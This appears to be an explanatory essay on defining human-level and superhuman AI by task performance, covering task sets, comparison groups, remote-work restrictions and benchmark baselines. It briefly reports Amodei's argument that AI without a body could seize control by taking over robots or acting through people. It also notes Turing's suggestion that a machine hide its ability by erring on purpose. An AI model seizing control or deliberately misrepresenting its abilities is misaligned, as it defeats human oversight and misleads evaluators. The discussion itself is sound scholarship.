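# Human-level and superhuman AI defined by task performance

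## What "human-level" and "superhuman" claim

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that performs at least as well as a stated group of people on a stated set of tasks. Superhuman AI performs better than the best people on a task or set of tasks. Both terms describe how well a system performs, not how it works inside or whether it experiences anything. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that is human-level across a broad range of tasks, though definitions differ on how broad the range must be and how high the level. Superintelligence, or ASI, means AI that far exceeds the best humans, or groups of them, on virtually all tasks. Several people claimed in September 2026 that human-level AI had arrived. Whether such a claim is true depends on which tasks and which people the speaker has in mind.

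### Superhuman at chess, useless at the rest

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the reigning world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Teaching slides from the University of Notre Dame point out that a machine like this can beat you at chess but cannot make coffee, order food in a restaurant, pass a philosophy course or negotiate a salary. It is superhuman at chess, but worse than a small child across the things an ordinary adult does in a week. Making it better at chess would not change either assessment.

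A claim about human-level AI has to state separately how well the system does each task and the range of tasks it does that well. Chess programs came to play excellently without the breadth that people had hoped would follow. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects examples of that hope. Allen Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. As late as 1976, the statistician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. The hope was reasonable because many mental abilities correlate in humans. But Newell and colleagues had also allowed that a device as unlike human thought as the wheel is unlike the leg might play excellent chess and teach us little about the mind, and chess programs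 turned out to be much closer to that.

Most AI systems since then have had a "jagged" profile, meaning they are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. A single label such as "human-level" describes these systems poorly, and the definitions that follow differ mainly in how they account for this unevenness.

### From Turing's game to OpenAI's charter

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. He argued that settling the question by how people ordinarily use the words would amount to running an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part. If the interrogator is wrong as often as before,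 the machine has done as well as the man. Turing liked typed messages because they separate intellectual from physical abilities. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.

The imitation game covers a broad range of tasks, since the interrogator can ask about sonnets, sums or chess. But it rewards resemblance to a human, so superhuman performance counts against a machine. A machine that did long sums instantly and perfectly would be easy to identify, and Turing's answer was that the program would make mistakes on purpose.

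Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed in 2005 to judge AI by the jobs it can do instead of by how well it imitates people. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes the proposal at length. To pass Nilsson's "employment test", AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the measure of progress is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. His sample included computer programmer, paralegal, roofer's helper, dishwasher and marriage counsellor. He expected some colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult, and replied that humans do all of those things. Nilsson meant the capability to automate a job, whether or not anyone automates it. He thought many existing jobs would disappear for other reasons, as buggy-whip making did.

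In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defined levels of machine intelligence to analyze Good's 1965 argument that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and so could build something better still. Chalmers distinguished AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average human; AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and AI++, or superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. These definitions are precise about level but barely specify the range of tasks a system must handle, because they put every system on one scale of intelligence. Chalmers knew this was a simplification, and later in the paper he drops the single scale and reruns the argument with specific capacities, such as programming ability, which can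 be compared between systems one at a time.

In an earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the cleverest people in "practically every field", and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he changed "practically every field" to "many very general cognitive domains". The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), a critic of the book, grants that the definition needs to cover many domains, because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess.

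OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, then adopted a definition of this kind in its 2018 charter. The charter gives the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Like Nilsson's test, this definition takes its tasks from the economy, but it requires systems to outperform humans, not just do acceptable work.

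### The template

Underneath the different wordings these definitions share a form:

Both definitions depend on a chosen set of tasks, a reference group of people, a measure of quality and a set of conditions. A system is **human-level** if, on at least a stated share of the tasks, the quality of its work under those conditions reaches a stated percentile of the group. It is **superhuman** if, on at least that share, the quality of its work exceeds the best of the group by a stated margin.

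The share of tasks on which the system reaches the required level is its coverage. Write q(t) for the quality of the system's work on task t, and h(t) for the quality at the chosen percentile of H on the same task. Then

coverage = (number of tasks in T with q(t) ≥ h(t)) ÷ (number of tasks in T),

and the human-level claim is that coverage is at least k. If a system reaches the median professional on 60 tasks out of 100, it is human-level for someone who set k at 50 per cent and falls short for someone who set it at 90. (Counting every task equally is itself a choice, and other rules for combining tasks exist.)

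T can be a single game, a list of occupations or everything that people do. H needs to be stated because people's abilities differ so much at almost any task, which is the first objection Keep the Future Human raises to the phrase "human level". The comparison group could be average adults, skilled professionals or world champions, and a percentile specifies how high the system must rank within it. Some definitions of AGI consist of a series of levels set by such percentiles.

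Q fixes what counts as better work, and C fixes the circumstances, meaning the time, money, tools and help that each side gets. The two are easy to confuse. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, imagines machines that replace every hairdresser while giving haircuts that are slightly worse in some respects and very cheap. These machines are below human level if Q is the quality of the haircut alone, but above it if Q is what customers choose at the going price. AI Impacts also considers a system that reproduces a human's work for ten billion dollars a year, and notes that people use "human-level" both to include and to exclude such a system. A system at any price matters for some questions, such as how governments and the public will react, but only one that costs no more than a human will replace workers.

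If k is 100 per cent, the system must match people on every task. Machines improve faster at some tasks than at others, so by the time a system matches people on the last task, it will be far ahead of them on many others. AI Impacts warns that the first machine to qualify may look more "very super-human" than "human-level", and that effects people expect from human-level AI may arrive before any machine qualifies.

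The margin in the superhuman definition separates a clear lead from a narrow one. In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky grades performance within one domain. His upper grades are weakly superhuman (better than all humans most of the time, and than most humans all of the time), strongly superhuman (better than all humans by a significant margin), and optimal. He includes the optimal grade because performance on some tasks has an upper limit. Nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, so no machine can be superhuman at it, and no machine could meet a definition that required superhuman performance on every task.

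Under the template, the chess program is superhuman when T contains only chess, H is everyone who plays, Q is the results of games, C is the ordinary rules and clock, and k is 100 per cent. If T is instead Nilsson's jobs, the same program's coverage drops to zero.

If T is a long list of jobs and H is, for each job, the people who do it for a living, then no single person is human-level. MIRI makes much the same point about Nilsson's test, which it calls a bit "unfair" because probably no single person could pass the vocational exams for a long list of occupations. A LessWrong post, *taboo human level intelligence*, makes a similar objection to comparing an AI with the best expert in each field, and recommends avoiding the term altogether. That seems too strong. Comparing a machine with workers across all occupations is reasonable for someone who wants to know what will happen to the division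 of labour, though it isn't a comparison with any one person.

### The charter in the template

OpenAI's sentence about economically valuable work fills some of the slots and leaves others empty.

| Slot | What the charter gives | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Task set T | "economically valuable work" | Which jobs or tasks, as of what date, and whether physical work belongs |
| Reference group H | "humans" | Average adults, people in the job, or the best in the job |
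| Percentile or margin | "outperform", so a tie is not enough | How far up H the system must come, and by how much it must win |
| Quality measure Q | Nothing | Who judges the work, and by what standard |
| Conditions C | "highly autonomous" | Time, cost, tools, and how much supervision is too much |
| Share k | "most", so presumably over half | Over half of what: occupations, tasks, hours or wages |

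The charter leaves enough undefined that two people could assess the same system on the same day and reach opposite verdicts. One might take T to be office work, H to be the average office worker and k to be 51 per cent. The other might include roofing and dishwashing in T, compare the system with the best people in each trade and take "most" to mean 90 per cent. Both readings fit the charter's wording. T can also change over time, because a task that a machine does for pennies may soon stop being valuable work. Unless the definition specifies a date, it then excludes the very tasks that the machine has mastered.

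Surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2022 used a tighter definition. They asked about the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and told respondents to ignore tasks, such as jury service, where being human is an advantage. That wording sets k at 100 per cent and includes cost and the absence of help in C, but it also leaves unspecified which human workers are meant. By contrast, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), the OpenAI chief executive's statement of what guides the company, repeats the mission about AGI without defining the term.

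### Why the definitions look only at results

Turing wanted his question to cover machines that work but whose builders cannot satisfactorily describe how, because they used largely experimental methods. Nobody could apply a definition based on mechanism to such a machine without first working out how it operates. Bostrom likewise leaves open how a superintelligence is built.

Consciousness raises a different difficulty because nobody can check it from outside. In a 1949 lecture, a Professor Jefferson said that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of emotions it has felt, and knows that it has written it. Turing answered that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same is true of other people, whom we politely assume to think. Chalmers gives a more practical reason for measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour,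 which is that systems whose outputs appear superintelligent would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. His reason is stronger because it doesn't depend on accepting Turing's comparison with other people.

Neither man thought he had explained consciousness this way, and a system's passing any of these tests isn't evidence for or against consciousness without a theory of what consciousness depends on. The LessWrong post suggests that the phrase "human-level intelligence" may lead people to read consciousness into it, because they believe every human brain is conscious.

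Some other objections to judging by behaviour are objections to a particular set of tasks T. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, reports that critics found Turing's test too behavioural, too focused on language and not grounded in the physical world. Adding physical tasks to T answers the last two complaints, but the first applies to any choice of tasks.

A harder problem is how to judge from a list of passed tasks whether a system can do tasks that aren't on the list. MIRI imagines a "Kludge AI", a combination of many narrow programs, which could be excellent at some things and still be unable to learn anything new. With enough programs, it would satisfy the template for a fixed T. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) lists eight notions of generality that researchers use, and one of its contrasts is between performing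 many predefined tasks and being trainable for any task. Coverage measures only performance on predefined tasks, unless T itself includes learning something unfamiliar.

Someone who passes a medical exam can almost certainly also follow a conversation and remember it the next day, so examiners don't need to check. The computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that human tests take such shared abilities for granted because their designers meant to distinguish one person from another. The same score can therefore be much weaker evidence of what a machine can do. Davis also doubts that human-level ability is a good guide to usefulness, since a new technology often changes the whole process instead of replacing a worker in the old one.

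Measuring performance also cannot settle which tasks matter. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to the charter's use of economic value as the criterion, arguing that it reduces complex social, scientific and engineering considerations to economic metrics. On the usual reading, for example, the charter's task set T excludes nursing one's own father at home but includes nursing someone else's father for a care company.

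## Choosing the tasks, and why many definitions stop at work done over the internet

Many recent definitions count only internet-accessible tasks, meaning tasks that a person could do from a computer with an internet connection. These definitions exclude nursing, paid or unpaid, because it involves physical care such as washing patients. A system can meet them even if it can't do simple physical tasks, such as lifting a cup.

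### Versions of the restriction

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Filan (2021) interviewed Ajeya Cotra, then a research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, about when AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. One of her reference points was a "virtual human", which could do the range of things a human worker can do remotely, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. AISafety.info gives the term in her written forecast as "virtual professional" and explains it as a program that can do most remote jobs. Cotra was forecasting AI's impact, not defining AGI. She thought such a system would be enough to make economic growth ten times faster, and that a somewhat less capable one, with gaps in its abilities, might be enough too.

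The "drop-in remote worker" is a similar definition. *Situational Awareness Summarized—Part 2* traces the phrase to Leopold Aschenbrenner's report *Situational Awareness*, where he uses it to argue that AI could take over AI research well before it could do everything. "Drop-in" suggests the further condition that an employer could give the system the same accounts, background and supervision as a new remote hire, without redesigning the job around it.

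In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" as having all the interfaces available to a human who works virtually, including text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard control, and internet access. It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Within this restricted set of tasks, Amodei requires a superhuman level of performance, much higher than Cotra's. The system must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, and more skilled than the most capable humans at whatever the interfaces allow.

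Google DeepMind's researchers set slightly different limits. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, grade general systems on a "wide range of non-physical tasks", including learning new skills. They think physical ability makes a system more general but is not required for AGI. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), also mostly at Google DeepMind, say in *From AGI to ASI* that an AI's interfaces with the world will matter greatly, but they leave robotics and legal constraints outside the scope of their report.

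"Non-physical" and "internet-accessible" cover different tasks. Watching a playground for signs of bullying is non-physical, but the teacher has to be there. Flying a drone from a desk in another country is arguably the reverse, since the pilot uses a network to move a physical object. Most office work fits both terms, which may be why people rarely distinguish them.

The phrase "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter could include or exclude physical work. Morris and colleagues note that OpenAI shut its robotics division in 2021, and infer that the company did not mean to include physical work. That is weak evidence, since a company can stop building robots and still count physical work in its definition.

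Some researchers reject the restriction to work done over the internet. The ultimate goal in *Physical AI* (2026) is a "physical AGI" that acts effectively across tasks, environments and kinds of robot body, and learns what it lacks without anyone redesigning it for each task. A system could meet Amodei's whole definition without meeting this one.

### Why stop at the network?

Robots lag behind software. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He explained that natural selection has had many millions of years to refine seeing and moving, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. The older skills feel effortless because they rely on a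 lot of unconscious machinery, which engineers have to rebuild. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox predicts anything, and reads it as a statement about which problems AI researchers find worth working on.

The lag has lasted, whatever its cause. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, written when GPT-4o was a current model, judged that robots able to clean a whole suburban house were still years away. In October 2026, *Physical AI* still left open whether the technology could support more than a growing set of predefined physical tasks. If a definition requires physical work, a system that could run a law firm would not meet it without capable robotic hands.

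This reason invites the suspicion that the tasks were narrowed to fit what machines could do, and the history partly supports it. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute writes in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to manipulate objects. She says AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a human could do at a computer connected to the internet. The restricted claim can still be true, but anyone who drops the words "at a computer" is claiming something closer to what Minsky predicted.

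The restriction is also practical because a tester can give a person and a machine the same interface. *taboo human level intelligence* quotes a forecasting question in which interviewers send identical exam questions electronically to a machine and three humans over two hours. Both sides have full access to the internet, and a disinterested third party scores the answers blind. The machine wins if it outscores at least two of the three humans. In a physical test, the testers would also have to decide how strong a robot's arm may be and whether it may use wheels.

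Another argument is that much of what people do to the world already passes through a network. Amodei considers the objection that AI without a body could not seize control of anything. He replies that it could take over existing robots such as self-driving cars, speed up robotics research, or act through people, who already do plenty of work for people they have never met. This is a good reason to care about internet-accessible tasks, but it doesn't show that only those tasks matter. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes a different milestone, an AI population that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. Such a population would have to keep power stations running and make its own chips, so a system that only met her earlier "virtual human" standard would fall far short.

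### How much work is left in

Estimates of how much work can be done remotely cluster around a third, but they measure different things. The best known comes from the economists Dingel and Neiman, who examined nearly 1,000 occupations during the 2020 pandemic. They used O*NET, an occupational database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, which doesn't record whether a job can be done at home, so they inferred this from survey answers about working conditions. They classified a job as non-remote if, for example, most respondents worked outdoors every day or the average respondent used email less than once a month. As Epoch AI reports, they concluded that 37 per cent of US jobs, which pay about 46 per cent of wages, can be done entirely from home.

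Epoch AI then looked at the tasks within each job, using GPT-4o to label every task in O*NET as remote or not. A person checked a small random sample of the labels. About 34 per cent of tasks were labelled remote, but only 13 per cent of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labelled that way, and only 18 per cent had all of their top three. Most occupations seem to mix remote and non-remote tasks, so a system that could do every remote task would take over a large part of many jobs but the whole of relatively few.

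The gap between 37 and 13 per cent may partly reflect different standards. In the pandemic people accepted remote versions of services that they would normally have wanted in person, whereas Epoch AI was asking what AI agents that control a computer might soon do. Epoch AI's labels also came from one model and were lightly checked, so 34 per cent is a rough figure.

A third of tasks could still matter a great deal. Epoch AI estimates the effect of automating only remote work with a standard production function:

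Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, R and N are the amounts of remote and in-person labour, A is a scale factor, α is the share of remote work (34 per cent), and ρ sets how easily one kind of labour can replace the other. In the pessimistic case ρ is −1, which makes the two kinds about as hard to swap as food and other goods. In-person work then becomes a bottleneck, and even unlimited remote labour raises output only to 1 ÷ 0.66, or about 1.5 times its starting level. If half the displaced remote workers move to in-person jobs, output rises to about 1.9 times its starting level, close to the doubling that Epoch AI reports. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, the two kinds of labour replace each other easily and output grows more than tenfold.

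Epoch AI favours the optimistic case, partly because US output fell by only about 9 per cent in early 2020 while roughly a third of workers went remote. This is weak evidence, since most of those workers kept doing their old tasks from home, which doesn't show that remote tasks can replace in-person ones. Epoch AI acknowledges this reading, but replies that it would mean more work can be done remotely than it assumed, so automation would still have a very large effect.

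### Border cases

A surgeon reads a scan, decides whether to operate, and operates. Reading the scan is internet-accessible because the hospital can send it as a file, but ordinary surgery isn't. So the set has to include individual tasks rather than the whole occupation. Some parts of diagnosis are less clear. A doctor on a video call can ask where it hurts but can't press on the abdomen, and Epoch AI notes that the pandemic's switch to telehealth may have lowered the quality of care. If the quality measure is a correct diagnosis, and that sometimes requires a physical exam, then a remote doctor is doing a harder version of the task. The AI should be tested on that version too, and compared with doctors who also work remotely. An operation becomes internet-accessible if the hospital has a surgical robot that a surgeon can control over a network, and Amodei's wording about controlling existing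 robots would include it.

Amodei lists directing experiments among the things that powerful AI can do. A scientist can choose the experiment, write the instructions and interpret the results over a network. Pipetting can't be done that way, and the technicians who do it deserve the credit for it. A fair comparison would give a human scientist the same technicians and forbid her to visit the laboratory. This may handicap her, because she is used to walking over to the bench and noticing that a sample looks wrong. Winning under these rules would therefore show only that a machine is better than a scientist working by message.

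An AI with access to a bank account could hire someone online to mend a roof. If that counts as doing the task, then nearly all physical work can be done over the internet, and the restriction excludes almost nothing. The forecasting question in *taboo human level intelligence* avoids this by forbidding both sides to consult additional humans. That rule suits an exam, but it would exclude management, which is real work that people do online. It seems better to count "get this roof mended within this budget" as a task and compare the AI with a person who has the same money and contacts. "Mend this roof" would still be excluded, since we don't say that a homeowner can mend roofs because she hired a roofer. However, this distinction hardly matters to someone worried about what an AI could bring about, because an AI that can hire a roofer can still get the roof mended.

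**A role that requires a legal person.** Suppose the law lets only a licensed human sign off a company's accounts, but an AI might do all the checking well. Surveys of AI researchers have made an exception for jury service, and a similar exception could apply here. In the wording that AI Impacts quotes, the exception covers only *aspects* of a task, so the checking would stay in the task set and only the signature would drop out. Morris and colleagues reach a similar result by asking what a system could do, whether or not anyone deploys it, so legal and social hurdles don't count against it. Either way, a finding that an AI is human-level at accounting tasks doesn't cover everything a client buys. A human accountant can be sued or lose her licence, and part of the value of her signature comes from that risk.

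These cases suggest a working rule. A definition should describe the task as something that a person at a computer is responsible for, list the equipment and people at the other end of the connection, and give the AI and the humans it is compared with access to everything on that list.

### Can the mind's work be separated from the body's?

Mitchell's deeper objection, in her 2021 essay *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, is that it is a fallacy to treat intelligence as something that happens all in the brain. She draws on research into embodied cognition to argue that human thought is closely linked to perception, action and emotion. If she is right, "cognitive tasks" are not a natural category that a definition can simply separate from other tasks and measure. Morris and colleagues partly agree, allowing that a system may need a body to build the knowledge of the world that some cognitive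 tasks require.

The best reply is that the objection concerns how a system acquires its abilities, while a performance definition depends only on whether it has them. For example, a task might be to help someone over a video call to stop a leak under a sink. A person who has never held a spanner may give poor advice, and so may an AI trained mostly on text. If the AI's advice is too poor, it will fail the task and its coverage will fall. If it succeeds, it has acquired the relevant knowledge some other way. The task set should contain plenty of tasks like this, which are done through a screen but deal with physical things.

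This reply works better for "internet-accessible" than for "cognitive" or "non-physical", because we can judge whether someone could do a job from a computer without a theory of where thinking ends and physical movement begins. But Mitchell still has a fair complaint about how results are reported. People also think while cooking, nursing and climbing scaffolding, so a high score on internet-accessible tasks doesn't cover everything the mind does.

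### Who picks the tasks

Suppose a system reaches the required level on 90 per cent of remote tasks and 10 per cent of in-person tasks. With Epoch AI's split of 34 per cent remote to 66 per cent in-person tasks, its coverage of all tasks is 0.34 × 90 + 0.66 × 10, or about 37 per cent. Its score is therefore 90 or about 37 per cent, depending on whether in-person tasks count. Scores could also vary widely within remote work, since the same system might do much better on a set with mostly programming tasks than on one with mostly negotiation tasks, or the reverse.

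Many definitions leave this choice open. Scientific American observes that the Google DeepMind levels come without a list of tasks, or a number of tasks that separates a narrow system from a general one. Meredith Ringel Morris, their lead author, told the magazine that finding the right tasks is still an active area of research. Short lists have the opposite fault. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks: making sense of a film, doing the same for a novel, working as a cook in whatever kitchen one is given, producing 10,000 lines of code without a bug, and translating proofs from ordinary mathematical prose into formal symbols. Morris and colleagues reply that failing some of these may show that a system isn't AGI, but it is unclear that passing them all would show that it is. (The kitchen would also drop out of any internet-accessible set.)

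The obvious remedy is to write down a long list and draw from it at random. If a tester draws n tasks and the system reaches the level on a share p of them, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

If a system succeeds at 60 of 100 tasks, the margin of error is nearly 10 percentage points either way, so the result only just supports a claim that it can do more than half of such tasks. The true margin is wider if the tasks are clustered, such as ten from each of ten occupations, because a system that fails one accounting task is more likely to fail another.

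Drawing tasks at random from a list stops the tester from choosing favourites, but it doesn't correct biases in the list itself. Lists of occupations favour work that is easy to write down. They might include "prepare monthly sales report", but they usually omit realizing that nobody reads the report, or knowing which colleague to ask before changing it, though such judgement may be much of what separates a good employee from a poor one. Benchmarks that start from real professional work, such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, come closer to capturing this, but someone still has to package each task so that a stranger could do it, and that person often does the hardest part, working out what the client wants. Online job markets have a further bias. Once customers try a chatbot before posting a job, the jobs they post are disproportionately those that chatbots can't do, so a sample from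 that market will understate what AI can do.

Morris and colleagues want testers to choose tasks that people value in real life, including for social and artistic reasons, even if that means giving up measures that are easy to automate or quantify. This is sensible advice, but it makes scoring harder, and someone has to decide whose values count, since no neutral list of tasks exists. The psychologist Gary Lupyan told Scientific American that tests of general intelligence are snapshots of current cultural values and conditions, and much the same is true of a list of jobs.

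Another problem is that developers can train on published tasks, deliberately or by accident. Mitchell complains that popular tests such as the SAT and the bar exam don't distinguish a system that regurgitates its training data from one that can learn flexibly. A system with internet access during the test may not even need to train on the tasks, since it can look up the published answers. Testers can keep tasks secret or keep writing new ones, but outsiders can't check whether secret tasks were fair or correctly marked.

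### Tasks that nobody has practised

Some critics think better sampling of tasks would not solve the problem. George (2017), in *What Can the Brain Teach Us About Building Artificial Intelligence?*, called reports of "human-level performance" meaningless as a measure of progress towards AGI. As an example, he used a program that DeepMind had trained to play the video game Breakout at what it called human level. George and his colleagues found that small changes to the picture, even to its brightness, made the program play much worse but did not affect people. He concluded that enough data and computation will solve almost any narrowly defined task. He wanted to reserve "human-level" for tests that require learning from few examples and coping with situations and tasks unlike those in training.

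François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, turned this complaint into a definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring new skills over a range of tasks. Skill alone doesn't count, because a developer can buy it with practice or build it in. In simplified form, the credit for learning a task is

generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

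Generalization difficulty is how much the task differs from what the system has already encountered, priors are the relevant knowledge it started with, and experience is the practice it had. If two systems play a new game equally well, but one needed an hour of practice and the other needed a thousand years' worth, they have the same skill and the first is far more intelligent. Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because its designers supplied nearly everything it needed to play chess.

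A defender of task-based definitions can accept most of this and include unseen tasks in the task set. Testers could give the system and the people a game, a piece of software or a set of office rules that is new to both, allow both the same practice, and compare the results. A system that has only memorized how to do its usual work would do badly. Morris and colleagues already require a general system to be able to learn new skills, and ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games without instructions, tests something similar.

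The reply doesn't settle the whole disagreement, because Chollet's formula penalizes a system for everything it learned beforehand and a comparison of results does not. An AI that picks up a new accounting package in an hour, after training on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, may be human-level at learning software by the task-based standard and still inefficient by Chollet's. An employer who wants the accounts done has little reason to care how much training the AI needed, but a scientist asking whether machines learn as people do has good reason to care.

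Testing on unseen tasks does not remove the sampling problem, because someone still has to choose the tasks, and people learn some kinds more easily than others. George argues that the brain learns quickly because evolution built in assumptions that suit this world, and that its generality has limits. Those assumptions help people with a puzzle about objects that bump into each other on a screen, but people would probably lose to an AI system on a puzzle about regularities in 10,000 columns of numbers, even if it were just as new to both. Most tests of novelty are also short. A two-hour game with unfamiliar rules samples only a little of the learning that a new employee does over months, such as how a particular firm works, whom to trust and which rules people ignore.

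## Choosing the humans to compare with

Even on a fixed set of tasks, the same score can be human-level or not, depending on which people the tester compares it with. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a test of graduate-level science with four options per question. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, which collects human scores from many tests, gives a score of 81.2 per cent for people who had or were working towards a PhD in the subject. People at the same stage in other subjects scored 21.9 per cent, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. A system that scored 60 per cent would be far ahead of the people from other subjects but well behind the specialists.

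### From any adult to the best in the world

The least demanding comparison group in common use is any adult. In practice this often means crowd workers, who do small paid jobs online. They scored only 34.5 per cent on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, but three volunteers got everything right on VPCT, a set of visual puzzles. "Any adult" is therefore an easy standard to meet on tasks that require study, but a hard one on tasks that nearly everyone picks up. It is useful for checking whether a machine lacks an ability that ordinary people share.

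A representative sample also consists of ordinary people, but the tester recruits them to match the population in age, education and other traits. This makes percentiles meaningful, since a system that beats 70 per cent of the sample probably beats about 70 per cent of the population.

Skilled adults are people who can already do the task, and experts are those who do it for a living or have a doctorate in the subject. An agency considering replacing its translators should compare the machine with them, because most adults can't translate. For claims of superhuman performance, the relevant comparison is with the best individual, and some definitions go further and use teams or whole research fields.

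### The levels of Morris and colleagues

Morris and colleagues define five levels of AI performance, plus a Level 0 for software without AI, such as a calculator. The table shows where they placed the systems of 2023.

| Level | Required performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
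| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, the leading chatbots wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level. On most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, they were at the Emerging level, so Morris and colleagues rated them Level 1 overall. They rated Deep Blue Level 4 even though it beat the world champion, perhaps because it won one short match, whereas later chess programs beat everyone.

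Existing definitions of AGI fall at different levels. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that existing chatbots were AGI because they could handle so many subjects and kinds of task. That definition corresponds to Level 1. Morris and colleagues think that Level 2 best matches many other definitions, and that the definition in OpenAI's charter, which they read as a threshold for replacing labour, fits Level 4 better.

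Above Level 1, the percentiles count only adults who have the relevant skill, and this changes the results a great deal. Suppose that a share s of adults can write computer code, and that a system beats everyone who can't, plus a share p of those who can. Its percentile among all adults is

(1 − s) + s × p.

If 5 per cent of adults can program, a system that is worse than every programmer is still at the 95th percentile of all adults. A system that matches the median programmer is at the 97.5th percentile. Everyone from beginners to brilliant programmers falls within the top five percentage points, so a high percentile among all adults is weak evidence that a system can do a programmer's job.

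Morris and colleagues don't apply this rule consistently. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it produces better images than most people can draw. But most people draw badly, so under the rule they shouldn't count. The rule also leaves unclear how much skill makes someone "skilled". For writing in English, Morris and colleagues would include every adult who is literate and fluent, which covers most native speakers. A magazine editor would compare the system with journalists, whose median skill is much higher. A system could therefore be Competent by the first standard and fall well short by the second.

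### A representative sample of adults

Google DeepMind's later framework, which Morris also worked on, compares AI with a different group of people. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide general intelligence into ten faculties, such as attention, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose testing AI systems and people on the same tasks under the same conditions. The people would be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the United States). They include the education requirement because real-world situations call for knowledge that people usually develop by adulthood and improve through schooling.

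The result for each of the ten faculties is the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. A system below the median on even one faculty is likely to struggle in some real-world settings. The framework is a proposal, and the profiles Burnell and colleagues show are of hypothetical systems.

This sample suits faculties that everyone has. Comparing a system's attention only with that of "skilled" adults would make little sense, because attention isn't a trade that only some people have learned. The same sample would set too low a standard for contract law or programming. Burnell and colleagues say that anyone deploying a system must also test it on the work it will do. The education requirement makes the standard somewhat higher than "the typical adult", especially in countries where many people leave school early.

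### When "human-level" means 60 per cent or 100 per cent

The choice of group changed the score that counted as human-level on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles from the same series as ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. When ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests, launched ARC-AGI-2, its results table had two rows for humans. The average test-taker scored 60 per cent, while a "human panel" was credited with 100 per cent because at least two people had solved each task.

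The panel was certain to score 100 per cent because of how the foundation chose the tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that nine or ten people on average tried each candidate task, and that the foundation kept only tasks that at least two of them solved.

Even without exclusions, pooling people raises the score a lot. If ten people each have a 60 per cent chance of solving a task, independently of one another, the chance that at least two solve it is

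1 − 0.4^10 − 10 × 0.6 × 0.4^9,

or about 99.8 per cent. A panel like this can get nearly everything right although each member fails four tasks in ten.

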